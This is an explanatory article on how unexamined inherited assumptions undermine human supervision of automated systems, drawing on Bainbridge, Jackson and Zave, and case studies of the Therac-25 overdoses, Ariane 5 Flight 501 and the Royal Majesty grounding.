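# Unexamined inherited assumptions in human supervision of automated systems

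## What inherited assumptions are and how people supervise machines

An inherited assumption is a condition that an automated system depends on to work properly and that somebody fixed at an earlier time or for an earlier setting. For example, a lift controller depends on the lift coasting a known distance after the motor stops, and a car's pedestrian detector depends on pedestrians resembling the ones in its training images. Engineers may establish such conditions carefully when they build the system. An assumption becomes unexamined when the equipment, surroundings or staff later change and the system's current supervisors keep relying on it without testing it.

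"Unexamined inherited assumption" describes a pattern and is not an established technical term. Fields that study parts of this pattern use their own terms. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must achieve before anyone builds it, write about domain assumptions. Psychologists who study control rooms and cockpits write about complacency and automation bias, and sociologists write about the normalization of deviance. All of these ideas apply when a person is watching a machine and something the machine depends on is no longer true.

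### Supervisory control and its ironies

Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. The operator is the person who supervises the machine while it runs and is expected to step in when it fails, such as a pilot using autopilot or a technician in a chemical plant's control room. The usual reason for keeping an operator is that the machine will eventually meet conditions its designers did not foresee.

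Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, made the best-known criticism of this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants but takes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching for faults and taking over when one appears. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for faults, and that automation erodes the skill they need to take over.

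Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. Bainbridge drew this finding from vigilance experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1950. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plant managers sometimes make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an operator whose attention never lapsed could not check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The plant uses a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard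 the operator should apply, and Bainbridge called the task impossible.

Operators have trouble taking over for other reasons. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing, and those who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. An operator responding to an alarm has had no such preparation, and usually needs more skill than in ordinary running because something unusual is wrong.

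Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This describes an inherited assumption almost exactly. If the concern was right, the plants were safe partly because of their staff's manual skills, and that protection would be lost as operators without those skills took over.

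Bainbridge based the argument on other people's studies, not a new experiment, and some of the results in the paper favour automation. In one study, people controlled a single process variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. The ironies apply most strongly to people whose only job is to monitor. Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators, though nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. A silent failure is one that triggers no alarm or failed check, so the output still looks right and the operator's attention is of little use against it.

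### What a machine needs from the world

Software engineering has a compact way of writing down what a system requires of its surroundings. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked it out in the 1990s; Zave dates its mature form to their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The central formula is

W, S ⊢ R

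R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, a description of how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world, where signals go in and out. W stands for facts about the world that are true whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S alone. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E, for environment, instead of W, and other authors use D or K, for domain knowledge.

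W is needed because a machine can sense and act on the world at only a few points. In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift car to rise to a floor and stop there. The controller cannot detect the car's position directly. It receives a signal from a sensor at each floor and can switch the motor on and off, so its specification amounts to switching off the motor when the sensor at the right floor comes on. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below floor level. Now suppose that a maintenance firm replaces the winding gear, so that the car coasts for 12 inches and stops 3.75 inches too high. The controller still switches off the motor at the same point as before, so an engineer who tested it against its specification would find no fault.

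Jackson separated such failures from ordinary programming errors. The hardware may work and the software may meet its specification, yet the result may still be disastrous. The accident in which an Airbus A320 landed in rain at Warsaw in 1993 may be an example. Van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines*, a survey of Jackson's ideas, that the cause may have been an implicit assumption in the design of the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. But on a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water while its wheels barely turn.

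Engineers can prove that the requirements (R) follow from the assumptions about the world (W) and the specification (S), but they cannot prove W in the same way. Zave and Jackson, quoted in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015), asked only that somebody check each statement in W informally. A valid proof can therefore rest on an assumption that was false from the start or became false later.

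The way engineers divide their work also tends to hide W. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) worked through the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. When the last paid-for visitor pushes the barrier, the software has to lock it before anyone else can push. Hydraulic damping in the barrier guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a visitor's push and entry, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the specification allows 760 milliseconds for the lock. The programmer needs that figure but does not need to know about the damping. Jackson counts this as a merit of specifications, and it is one for building the machine. But somebody who reuses the program years later with a lighter, faster barrier may find the time limit in the code and no record of the hydraulics that justified it.

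### When an assumption is inherited and unexamined

In an invented example, a clinic keeps medicines in a storeroom that must stay between 15 and 25 °C. A thermostat on the storeroom wall turns a heater on when it measures less than 18 °C and off when it measures more than 20 °C. This meets the requirement because the air at the thermostat is about as warm as the air at the shelves. During a renovation, builders move the thermostat into the corridor, which has its own radiators and stays at 22 °C all winter. The thermostat therefore meets its specification by keeping the storeroom heater off, and the medicines cool to 11 °C.

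The clinic's caretaker conscientiously checks the thermostat's display every morning and reads 22 °C. The check cannot reveal the error, because the display depends on the same false assumption as the heater. Checking the display more often would not help, but a cheap thermometer on the medicine shelf would.

An assumption belongs to the pattern if it meets three conditions. First, safety must depend on it, as the safety of the medicines depends on the temperature at the thermostat matching the temperature on the shelf. Second, someone must have made it earlier or elsewhere, as the original installer did by hanging the thermostat in the storeroom. A guess that the present staff made last week may be just as dangerous, but it is not inherited. Third, the assumption must be untested in the present setting. If the caretaker had compared the display with a thermometer on the shelf after the renovation,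 the assumption would still have been inherited, but no longer unexamined.

A period without problems tests an assumption only if it included conditions that would have shown the assumption to be false. If the renovation took place in May, the storeroom might stay within its limits until November without the heater, and the staff might take those six months as proof that the new arrangement works. But those months provide almost no information about the heater, because it was never needed.

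### Equipment, input data and operators

Inherited assumptions in automated systems fall into three kinds by subject. Some concern the equipment, such as the coasting distance of the lift and the damping of the turnstile. These are often the easiest to state, because each is a number that somebody can measure again. They are also easy to make false by accident, since the person who replaces a part may never have seen the software.

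Another kind of assumption is that an input signal still indicates what it used to indicate. The clinic's thermostat is one example. Van Lamsweerde gives another, an automatic handbrake meant to release when the driver wants to set off. No sensor can detect that intention, so the imagined design treats a rise in engine speed as a sign of it. Air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver has no intention of moving. An engineer who thought only about brakes and drivers would have had no reason to look at the air conditioning.

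Machine learning makes assumptions about data harder to find, because developers train the system on examples, and the range of those examples sets limits that may not be written down anywhere. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, looked for such limits in an automatic braking system that combined a trained pedestrian detector with a fixed braking rule. They generated scenes in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. Some of these failures call for a better detector, while others, such as those in extreme fog, show that the developers never stated the conditions in which the system was meant to operate. The simulations show that such failures can happen,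 but not how often they would happen on a road.

The remaining kind of assumption is that the operator will be watching, will understand the alarm, will have the skill to respond and will respond in time. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people will do expectations, and notes that the machine cannot enforce them, so they may need written procedures. The machine also tends to change the people these assumptions describe. Jackson said that W must describe the world as it will be after the machine is installed, and he named human habits and skills among the things that a new system changes in ways that are hard to predict. The fading skills that Bainbridge described are an example. Before automation, "the operator can control the plant by hand" is true. The decision to automate relies partly on that fact, but the automation makes it less true over the following years.

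### Complacency, automation bias and normalization of deviance

Researchers who study automation borrowed the term complacency from aviation. In 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme that collects confidential incident reports from pilots and others, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants, and so missing failures or noticing them late. The word "unjustified" matters because a person who seldom checks a system that hardly ever fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. Researchers have argued over how to distinguish complacency from a sensible division of attention, and over whether complacency explains anything.

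Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters after a faulty accounting system reported losses at their branches. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and so came to the unlikely belief that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

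Complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes both largely to where people direct their attention, and finds them in experts as well as novices. Neither is the same as an unexamined assumption. The clinic's caretaker, for example, checks the display every day and so is not complacent in the ordinary sense. Paying attention to the machine protects against a false assumption only if the failure leaves a sign where the operator is looking.

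Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has happened so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a study of the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The group knows about the departure, at least at first, and has discussed it, whereas most inherited assumptions go undiscussed because nobody now at work remembers that there was anything to discuss.

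### Why most assumptions go untested

A supervisor doesn't have time to test every assumption. Jackson argues that it is also impossible in principle, because any general statement about the physical world can have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, the statement that a lift car coasts 8 inches may be false if the cable is icy, the car is overloaded, or a pallet is wedged in the shaft.

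Designing a system to avoid one assumption usually introduces others. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), illustrates this with a traffic light. The specification is that the lights for crossing directions are never green at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work. An engineer who did not want to depend on drivers could have steel walls rise from the road on red, or let the lights control the cars by radio. Safety would then depend on the walls or the radio, and it would still depend on the power supply.

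Relying on untested assumptions is often reasonable as well as unavoidable. Tests take time and money, some interrupt the service they are meant to protect, and a long record under varied conditions is evidence that an assumption holds. Godfrey and his co-authors advise engineers to decide, for each assumption, whether the system should guard against its failure, given how likely the failure is and how serious the consequences would be. They judge that power cuts in Waterloo are rare enough for a traffic light's designer to ignore. Where cuts are common, the specification might add a back-up battery to keep the lights flashing red in every direction, so that drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop.

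This is sensible advice, but the estimate of likelihood is specific to one place. If a city with frequent power cuts buys the Waterloo design, it also inherits the decision to ignore power cuts, probably without the reasoning behind it. A change of place, parts, data or staff is therefore a good time to re-examine assumptions that were rightly left alone before.

Designers may also leave an assumption untested because they expect an operator to notice if it fails. Operators sometimes do, as when a driver sees that a traffic light has gone dark. But relying on this replaces an assumption about the world with one about the operator, and Bainbridge's argument gives the most reason to doubt that second assumption where the system has worked well for longest. Testing is most important for assumptions whose failure would do serious harm before the operator could see that anything was wrong.

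## Therac-25: software reused without its hardware protection

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had adapted the control software from earlier machines but left out some of the independent hardware that had kept those machines safe when the software went wrong. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner had little direct information about how AECL developed and tested the software, and inferred most of what they wrote about it.

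### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

A medical linear accelerator destroys tumours with a beam of electrons, which treats shallow tissue directly. For deeper tissue, the machine puts a target in the beam to convert the electrons into X-rays. In the early 1970s AECL and a French company, CGR, built the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and later the Therac-20, which could deliver either X-rays or electrons. Both were older CGR machines with a minicomputer added for convenience. They could run without the computer, and they kept their interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam.

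AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control and began selling it in late 1982. Eleven clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Because the computer could monitor the hardware, AECL decided not to duplicate all the earlier safety mechanisms. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents. Reusing code can pass on the assumption that hardware will make its errors harmless, without anyone noticing that the new machine lacks that hardware.

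Much of the danger came from a turntable that moved different equipment into the beam. For electron treatment, it carried magnets that spread the beam over a safe area. For X-rays, it carried the target and a filter that evened out the radiation. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A third position held a mirror for aligning the patient with a light, and the beam was supposed to stay off. If the machine produced the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated beam could reach the patient. Manufacturers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

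### The six overdoses

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, although a small area can tolerate more. The estimates below are uncertain because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
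|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much less than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
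| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications; already had terminal cancer |

Investigators traced the two Tyler accidents to one software fault and the 1987 Yakima accident to another. Nobody can now establish which errors caused the first three overdoses. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the 1987 Yakima accident.

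### How fast editing defeated the software

Before each of the Tyler accidents, the operator entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the corrected entry and the message "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when tasks running at the same time happen to act in a particular order. The Therac-25's tasks exchanged information through shared variables, and the error developed as follows:

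1. A keyboard task stored the treatment mode that the operator typed. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the task set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
2. A data-entry routine read the stored mode, loaded the matching beam settings and started setting several magnets that bend the beam. This took about 8 seconds.
3. The programmer had meant the software to notice any edit made during those 8 seconds. But it looked for edits only while a second flag was on, and a delay subroutine turned that flag off at the end of its first run, with more magnets still to set. The software missed any edit after that.
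4. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine looked at the completion flag. The flag showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, even if the operator had since moved it away. The routine therefore finished and did not read the mode again.
5. Meanwhile, a separate task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to match it.

As a result, the turntable was in the electron position while the beam had X-ray settings. The software apparently had no check to detect the mismatch.

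After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler clinic, found what triggered the error by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Hager had to practise before he could edit fast enough to produce the error at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

The software therefore relied on the assumption that operators would not complete a correction while the magnets were being set. This held for slow typists, but the Tyler operator had become quick through long experience. AECL had also made data entry faster. Operators had complained about having to type in values they had already set by hand in the treatment room, so AECL let them copy those values by pressing return. The computer still compared the two sets of values, but copied values always matched.

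### How a counter skipped the turntable check

The error behind the 1987 Yakima accident occurred later in the preparation for treatment. While the machine got ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The computer started its tasks every tenth of a second, so if the set-up routine ran once in each cycle, the check was off for about a tenth of a second every 26 seconds.

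At Yakima, the operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, when Class3 was zero. The software turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path and neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. AECL corrected the error by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

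Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal either fault. Miller, whom Leveson and Turner quote, pointed out that both accidents required an operator to act within a very short period, and that these machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. He concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results even when the software fails.

### What the Therac-20's safe record proved

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, looked for the same editing fault in the centre's Therac-20. He could not reproduce it at first, but he noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months, and had done so since the centre acquired the machine. The students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways.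 Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses because of the same software error that had killed two patients at Tyler.

On the Therac-20, the independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. Its injury-free record was evidence that the software and the circuits were safe together, but little evidence about the software alone. In Jackson's formula W, S ⊢ R, the circuits were part of W, and AECL removed them while keeping part of S. Blown fuses were better evidence about the software than the lack of injuries, but nobody had connected the blown fuses with a programming error until the Tyler accidents.

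AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so the company may never have argued explicitly from the Therac-20's record. But it did generally trust software that had worked for a long time. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*, describes this as confusing reliability with safety. The Therac-25 software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Reliability measures how often a program fails, but safety also depends on what happens when it does, and the same error that stopped a treatment on the Therac-20 killed patients on the Therac-25.

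### The 1983 hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a systematic search, made before an accident, for the ways a system could cause harm. AECL carried one out on the Therac-25 in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back through the failures that could produce it. Engineers assign a probability to each basic failure and combine these probabilities. For two independent failures with probabilities p and q, the probability of the event is p × q if both must occur, or approximately p + q if either is enough and both probabilities are small.

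AECL's final report on the analysis stated three assumptions about the software:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
- Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

Software does not wear out, but a program can contain errors from the start. The other two assumptions excluded such errors from the analysis. The fault tree had a box labelled "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and another for the wrong energy, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹. These figures apparently covered only hardware failures, and the report justified neither. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ is the chance per treatment, it means one failure in 250 million treatments. The Tyler clinic had two failures of roughly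 this kind within three weeks.

The claim about extensive testing was also weak. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done a small amount of testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. Because AECL wrote down its assumptions, readers could at least see that the analysis left out programming errors. But the probabilities looked like estimates for the whole computer, and a reader who saw only the numbers would not have known that they excluded these errors.

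### A microswitch fix and a factor of 100,000

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton accident and suspected one of the three microswitches that indicated the turntable's position. Its engineers found that a single electrical fault could make the signal ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed. AECL then told hospitals that this and related changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

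*Medical Devices* suggests that AECL may have obtained the figure by multiplying the probability of a microswitch failure, typically about 10⁻⁵, by the probabilities for the other interlocks. This calculation would be valid only if the failures were independent, and it would leave out the software. If Miller was right about Hamilton, the new switch design could not have prevented the overdose, because the software had skipped the check that used the switches.

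The estimate affected how staff at Yakima interpreted the first injury there, in December 1985. Their machine had received the modifications in September. The clinic's physicist later wrote that the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety. They considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the striped burn. They eventually recorded the cause as unknown.

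Others had recommended protection that did not depend on identifying the right fault. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic proposed an independent sensor for the turntable. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not do so at the time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL still let operators resume it up to three times, down from five.

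After the 1987 accident, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use of the machine. AECL's final repair plan included the independent sensor and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL added more interlocks after a later safety analysis, because an inspector could not be highly confident in the code that controlled beam scanning and energy. These changes restored some of the protection that the Therac-20 had, and they could protect patients from software errors that nobody had found.

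### What the operators could have known

Therac-25 operators sat outside a shielded treatment room and relied on a console that often interrupted them with unexplained messages. Some messages showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not mention the codes. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

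When the machine detected a fault that it classed as less serious, it paused and let the operator continue by pressing the "P" key. At Hamilton, the console indicated that the patient had received no dose, so the operator pressed "P" to try again, as standard procedure allowed. The machine paused five times before it required a reset. In the first Tyler accident, the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the planned 202 units of radiation. That operator also pressed "P". The patient had received a massive overdose, but the reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the ion chambers that measured the dose.

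Continuing the treatment was a reasonable response to an apparent underdose from a machine that often paused. The operators' behaviour looks like automation complacency, but studying the console more carefully would mainly have shown them the same false reading, just as the caretaker in the clinic example kept reading a misplaced thermostat.

The patients were a better source of information. The woman at Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. Still had asked almost exactly the right question, but only AECL had the information to answer it.

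Some failures were within the clinics' control. During the first Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so when the operator pressed "P" again, she could not tell that the patient was getting up from the table. Working monitors might have spared him the second exposure, but they could not have prevented the first, which probably lasted less than a second.

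AECL also withheld information that might have changed how clinics interpreted these events. In February 1986 it sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. After the first Tyler accident, according to Hager, AECL staff said they knew of no overexposures, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury the previous summer. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second Tyler patient received his overdose.

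Leveson and Turner call the poor interface a side issue and argue that a manufacturer cannot expect operators to verify a machine without giving them a way to detect its errors. They credit users with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. Hager reproduced the editing fault, and a clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL dismissed as redundant. The staff had good reason to take the patients' injuries more seriously than the console, but before Hager's experiments they had little chance of discovering why the injuries did not match what the console showed.

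### Ariane 5 and the limits of a backup

Reused software also destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. One function, which aligned the sensors before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

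Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed became too large for the software to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The unit running the software shut down, as its backup had for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

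The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that they had used trajectory data to decide this, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Unlike the Therac-25, Ariane 5 kept its hardware protection, which was a second identical unit. This protected against random breakdowns but not against an error that both units shared. The Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

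### Leveson's view thirty years later

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that some of the technical limits of the 1980s had disappeared. The Therac-25 had too little memory to keep a detailed record of what its software did. Such records are now common, and the problem is picking out signs of increasing risk from a large amount of data. Interfaces have also become more sophisticated, but Leveson had reviewed newer safety-critical systems in which an operator could turn off an alarm without leaving any indication for the next operator.

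Leveson saw less progress in how engineers think about software. Many still replace hardware interlocks with software, or let software control the interlocks that remain. Overconfidence in reused software is "still rampant", and some government standards treat long use elsewhere as evidence of safety. But in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, Leveson and Weiss proposed requirements for reusing software safely and demonstrated them in a spacecraft case study.

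Radiation overdoses have continued since the Therac-25, including some in which operators could not see or respond to error messages. Leveson objects that investigators blamed the operators in these cases instead of the design. She praises how the FDA responded once it understood the Therac-25 accidents, but considers its later regulation of medical software weak. She also criticises safety standards for focusing on whether a program meets its requirements. In her judgement, almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, which makes the coding errors in the Therac-25 unusual.

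Leveson, who has developed her own hazard analysis method, directs her strongest criticism at numerical risk estimates. She writes that before every software-related accident she has investigated or read about, a probabilistic assessment had persuaded decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people who study accidents rarely see the systems for which such estimates proved adequate.

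Leveson offers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as an alternative. It bases safety decisions on verifiable evidence and does not allow estimates of the probability of future events. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarine in the programme. This suggests that an organisation can manage a dangerous technology without probabilistic estimates, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from excluding them and how much came from the programme's other rules.

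## Royal Majesty: an autopilot that did not check its position source

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts on 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers believed it was. The cable to its GPS antenna had separated the day before, and the autopilot had followed estimated positions ever since. AECL had designed both the software and the hardware of the Therac-25, but the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot came from two manufacturers, each of which had made assumptions about the other's equipment.

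In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from testimony, ship's records and tests of the receiver.

### From Bermuda to Nantucket

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition, which may have been true at the time. Soon after departure he set the autopilot to follow a programmed track. In this mode the autopilot compared the ship's position with the track and corrected for wind and current.

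The position came from a GPS receiver, which calculates it from satellite signals. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable separated enough to interrupt those signals. They returned briefly, then stopped for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a new position from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current. The wind pushed the ship steadily west-south-west, while the bridge display showed it on its intended track.

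At about 22:20 the next evening, the ship suddenly veered, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw the island of Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. Nobody was hurt. Tugs freed the ship a day later, and the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million.

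### What the receiver sent and what the autopilot read

Raytheon made the receiver, and the German company STN Atlas made the autopilot. The two devices communicated using NMEA 0183, a message format published by the US National Marine Electronics Association.

| Part of the message | What the receiver sent during dead reckoning | How the autopilot handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Device label | "GP", meaning a GPS receiver | Used it to recognise the chosen position source |
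| Latitude and longitude | Estimated positions that changed as the ship moved | Steered by them |
| Status bits | "Invalid" | Did not read them |

Raytheon had designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device. Dead reckoning was a sensible fallback then, because the GPS satellite system was still incomplete and navigators commonly used dead reckoning. The message format let a receiver report which of its modes it was using, but dead reckoning was not one of the listed modes. Raytheon therefore kept the GP label and changed the status bits to "invalid", assuming that any connected device would read them.

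STN Atlas's designers expected a device labelled GP to send only satellite positions. They assumed that a receiver without a satellite signal would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. In the first two cases, the autopilot would have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted the change on every display. A repeated position would have set off an alarm.

This was a defensible reading of the standard. Blank fields were the most common way to report missing data, because most message types had no status field. STN Atlas also pointed out that its autopilot read an older type of position message, and the type recommended for GPS appeared only after the company had finished designing the interface. The NTSB replied that STN Atlas claimed compatibility with the standard and could have programmed the autopilot to read the status bits. It also thought Raytheon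 should have labelled the receiver as an integrated instrument, a category for devices that combine several sources.

The two companies had little chance to discover the mismatch during installation. STN Atlas sold the autopilot to the shipyard in 1988, but construction delays kept it in storage until 1992. STN Atlas said it had learned during construction that a second receiver would back up the GPS, but had not learned that the GPS would switch to dead reckoning.

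In tests after the accident, investigators disconnected both the satellite signal and the speed and heading inputs, and the receiver kept sending its last position. STN Atlas had planned for this failure. The cruise line had installed the speed and heading inputs as a backup, but they prevented the autopilot from detecting a loss of satellite signal that it should otherwise have detected.

### Why no alarm sounded on the bridge

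The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and compared it with the receiver's. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, it sounded a loud alarm. This worked as long as the receiver used satellites, but once it switched to dead reckoning, both devices were doing the same calculation:

receiver's position = last satellite position + movement estimated from speed and heading

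autopilot's position = last satellite position + movement estimated from speed and heading

Both position estimates used speed and heading from the same instruments and left out the same drift, so the difference between them stayed close to zero throughout the voyage and the installed alarm could not detect the growing error. The error reached 17 miles in the 33.2 hours from 13:12 on 9 June to 22:25 on 10 June, an average of about 0.51 miles, or 950 metres, an hour. At that average rate, the ship was more than 200 metres from its displayed position within 13 minutes. An alarm that compared the receiver with an accurate independent source could have sounded before the ship had been at sea for two hours.

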